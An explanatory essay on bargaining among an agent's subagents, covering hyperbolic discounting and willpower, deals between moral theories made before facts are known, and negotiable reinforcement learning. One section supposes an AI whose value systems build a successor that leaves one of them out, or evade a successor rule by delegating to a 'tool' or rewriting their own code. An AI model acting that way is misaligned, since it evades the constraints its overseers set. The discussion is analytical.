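The players inside a person can also be that person at different times. In an example that Warren Quinn adapted from Derek Parfit, someone wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Every day for ten years, she can turn it up by one setting and receive $1,000. She can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so accepting seems rational every day. By the end she has more than $3.6 million, but is in so much pain that she would give it all up to return to the first setting. Each day's self gains by accepting and adds imperceptibly to the pain of later selves. Unlike the prisoners, these selves choose in sequence, and each knows what the earlier ones chose.

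The psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed a theory of willpower from this kind of conflict. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, so that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Ainslie and Monterosso report that behavioural research has consistently found *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward is divided by its delay. A simple version of the formula is

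*V* = *A*/(1 + *D*),

where *A* is the size of the reward and *D* is the delay in days.

Suppose someone decides each evening whether to stay up late. Staying up is worth 6 to her immediately, while going to bed on time is worth 10 the next day. In the evening she compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and stays up. But the day before, she compares 6/2 = 3 with 10/3 ≈ 3.3 and plans to go to bed on time. So every night she abandons the right plan she made the day before. Exponential discounting would not produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the two values the same.

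She can overcome the problem by choosing for a series of nights at once. The table gives the total value of each policy on the first evening.

| Nights in the series | Always stay up | Always go to bed on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

With four nights at stake, she prefers going to bed on time. Under exponential discounting, combining the nights would make no difference, because the same policy would be better by the same ratio each night.

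But she can't choose for her future selves. Tonight she would most like to stay up and have them all go to bed on time, which is worth about 13.8 over four nights. Each later self would like the same exception, and if they all take it, tonight's self gets only 12.5. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie argues that people come to see repeated, similar choices as moves in a bargaining game that resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If she stays up tonight, she has reason to expect that she will stay up tomorrow too, which gives her an extra motive to go to bed. Ainslie thinks we experience this motive as willpower.

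How strongly tonight's choice has to predict later ones depends on how many nights she considers. Staying up tonight gains her 1. Over the next three nights, going to bed on time is worth about 1.33 more to her than staying up, so a lapse is a mistake only if it makes her at least 75 percentage points less likely to keep to the policy on those nights. Over the next 29 nights, going to bed on time is worth about 7.3 more, and a drop of 14 points is enough. Hyperbolic discounting creates the temptation but also helps her resist it, because distant rewards keep enough value to add up.

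This mechanism needs no outside enforcer, and it doesn't need a later self to punish an earlier one, which would be impossible. It works only if tonight resembles other nights. If she can tell herself that tonight is an exception because it is her birthday, staying up predicts little about whether she will stay up tomorrow. This is why clear rules with few exceptions are easier to keep, even when they are stricter than necessary.

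The mechanism can also work in reverse. If she expects to stay up every night whatever she does now, she loses 1 by going to bed tonight and achieves nothing. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, an online post on conflict between an agent's successive selves, describes a pattern in which these selves keep punishing one another and none has a reason to stop. It also explores conditions under which they could cooperate, and suggests that a stable identity may help create them.

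As evidence for the theory, Ainslie and Monterosso cite research on how hyperbolically discounted rewards combine. Such research can show that people become more patient when they choose for a whole series at once, as in the table. It is weaker evidence that someone who is free to choose each night treats tonight's choice as a prediction of the rest. She might instead have formed a habit, or be avoiding thoughts of the television.

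Intertemporal bargaining also has an advantage over bargaining between moral theories, because the selves share a long-term interest. In the example, they all want the person to be well rested next month and disagree only about tonight. A subagent whose moral theory counts animal welfare and one whose theory doesn't may disagree just as much about next month as about today. If one breaks a deal, the other can predict more broken deals and stop cooperating, but breaking the deal doesn't in itself harm a long-term interest they share.

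### Building a successor that leaves some out

Repeated dealings and self-prediction only help if every subagent is still there. In the earlier example of an AI building its successor, a majority of the value systems could leave the rest out of it and never have to return their favours. The Boston workshop participants who raised this problem called it *ensemble stability*. Their workshops were part of MIRIx, a programme of research meetings supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety.

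Suppose an AI has three value systems with equal votes. If all three remain, each expects to achieve 50% of what it could with complete control. In a successor that represents only two of them, those two each expect 70% and the third gets nothing. Any two would therefore gain by building such a successor, and they have enough votes to do so even under a two-thirds threshold.

One participant in the *Polymath* discussion replies that this is almost the same as a majority forming a permanent voting bloc. The two differ because the delegates believe a lottery will decide each vote. A bloc would expect to win some later votes and lose others, while a single draw over the successor would settle all of them at once. The same participant thinks the supposed lottery might still help, because the delegates could agree beforehand never to vote for such a successor.

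Whether all three value systems would sign depends on how likely each thinks it is to be left out. If each is equally likely to be left out, an unrestricted vote gives each an expected 2/3 × 70% ≈ 47%, so they all prefer an agreement that guarantees 50%. But a value system that is more than 71% sure of being included does better by refusing. The participant recognises that a value system might refuse to sign if it knows it will be able to exclude its opponents before they can exclude it. Even if all three sign, any two will still have a reason to break the agreement later, so it needs reliable enforcement.

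A real lottery would make matters worse, for the reason Ecoffet and Lehman rejected lotteries. A value system with few votes could keep proposing a successor that served only its own values until it won a draw, and no later vote could reverse the result.

Since none of the voting systems the workshop participants tried was reliable, the alternative was a special rule for building successors, such as requiring every value system to agree. They thought this could work only if "successor" were defined without loopholes, which would be hard. An AI could gradually hand over its decisions to a program it classified as a tool, or rewrite its own code until some of its value systems had no effect. A definition broad enough to cover these cases might also cover ordinary software updates. A value system with 1% of the votes could then block routine maintenance until the others gave it what it wanted.

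### A deal made before the facts are known

Some deals look unfair even when everyone keeps them. The computer engineer Wei Dai posed a puzzle about moral theories that trade influence before the agent learns an important fact. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, T and C, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the universe is large. T is a form of total utilitarianism, so it values full control over the future at 100 if the universe is large but only 1 if it is small. C is a common-sense theory that values full control at 1 in either case. Both theories value half control half as much.

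Without a deal, each theory has half the control whether the universe is large or small. The expected value is 0.5 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.45 for T and 0.5 for C. One possible deal gives T full control if the universe is large and C full control if it is small.

| | T | C |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5.45 | 0.50 |
| Full exchange | 10.00 | 0.90 |
| Gain | 4.55 | 0.40 |

Both theories gain from this deal. The Nash formula also selects it, with equal control as the disagreement point, so the deal doesn't depend on one theory being a poor negotiator. The person then discovers that the universe is small. Under the deal, T no longer influences what she does, although she still thinks T is as likely to be true as C.

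There is a good case for keeping the deal. The odds were known when the deal was made, and if the universe had turned out to be large, C would have had to give up its half of the control. If the person always cancels such deals once she knows which theory has lost, neither theory can expect the gains in the table.

But keeping the deal makes her present duties depend on the order in which she learned things. Another person might have the same credences but have known the size of the universe before she first thought about morality. Her theories would have had no deal to make, so T would still have half the control. Both people now have the same evidence and moral beliefs, but the first must ignore utilitarianism completely. The timing of her imaginary parliament does not seem to justify this difference.

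The consequences can be even more extreme when the credences are unequal. If the person has only 10% credence in T, T can offer C its tenth of the control in a small universe in return for C's nine-tenths in a large one. C gains 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and loses 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it is no worse off. If the universe turns out to be large, the person must then do everything T recommends, although she is 90% sure that C is true.

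She could avoid this by changing which deals bind her. She could disregard the deals her theories would have made on her old evidence and keep those they would have made at that time on the evidence she has now. If they had known that the universe was small, T would not have given up its half of the control, because C had nothing to offer in return. T therefore keeps its half, and she no longer has to ignore a theory she takes seriously.

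However, this solution removes all the gains from this kind of deal. If the universe is large, the revised agreement again gives each theory half the control, since C would have known that it would get nothing in return for giving up its share. Before Jenny learns whether the universe is large, T can therefore expect only 5.45 and C only 0.5, as if they had never traded. Deals that don't depend on an unknown fact would survive, such as her agreement to let the two die and reduce extinction risk. Deals that settle a conflict by tossing a coin would survive only if she made an exception for chance events that had not yet happened when the theories agreed.

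Her choice should depend on what the parliament is for. If it is only a way of working out what her current beliefs recommend, she cheats nobody by revising an imaginary contract. The argument for keeping the original deal is stronger if her subagents are real parts of her that will refuse to cooperate in future if she breaks it, or if she wants a policy that serves all her theories as well as possible over her whole life.

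### Giving more weight to the better predictor

T and C agreed about the odds and differed only in how much was at stake. Subagents that disagree about the odds can also make deals that shift control between them. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) studies a machine that acts for two people with different goals and beliefs. Its mathematics applies equally to two subagents.

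In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure they will show a green one. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, although it will certainly leave one of them with nothing.

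The general result concerns policies that have no Pareto improvement when each party judges them by its own beliefs before the machine acts. Any such policy maximises

*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, where E₁ is an expectation according to the first party's beliefs and E₂ according to the second's. Each expectation is an average over the things the machine might observe, weighted by how likely that party thinks each one is. Once the machine has made a particular observation, only the terms for that observation still matter. The first party's utility then counts in proportion to *w*₁ multiplied by the probability it had given to the observation, and likewise for the second party.

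For example, suppose two subagents start with equal weights, and the agent observes something to which the first had given a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.4. The new weights are proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4, so they become 2/3 and 1/3. Before the observation, an action worth 3 to the second subagent would have beaten one worth 2 to the first, by 1.5 to 1. Now the first subagent's action wins, by 4/3 to 1. After a total of five independent observations with the same probabilities, the first subagent has about 97% of the weight.

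If the subagents have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the result is the fixed weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem. In Wei Dai's puzzle, any fixed weights that count C more than T, but less than 100 times as much, would give T control of a large universe and C control of a small one. T loses its say in the small universe because it has less at stake there, whereas Alice or Bob loses theirs in the cake example because of a wrong prediction.

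Desai and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed the agent's moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so that moves failed 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had given this run of successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. When the ground really was slippery, the first move failed. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

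The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether real parties would accept its results, because the simulated agent followed its program and neither party could leave. The researchers also simulated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. On the solid ground, the second party's expectations fell sharply when the agent changed direction, and on the slippery ground, the first party's collapsed after one move. The researchers acknowledge that a losing party might be tempted to stop cooperating at this point. The policy is efficient by the standards the parties had at the start, but that gives the loser no reason to stay.

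The case for shifting weight also depends on the subagents having different beliefs. Modules that learn separately may well make different predictions, and the theorem then describes the deals they should want. The moral theories in one person's parliament would normally share her beliefs about the facts, so their weights would stay fixed. A modeller could give them different forecasts, but it would be odd for a theory that forbids eating meat to gain influence over someone's diet because its delegates predicted the weather better.
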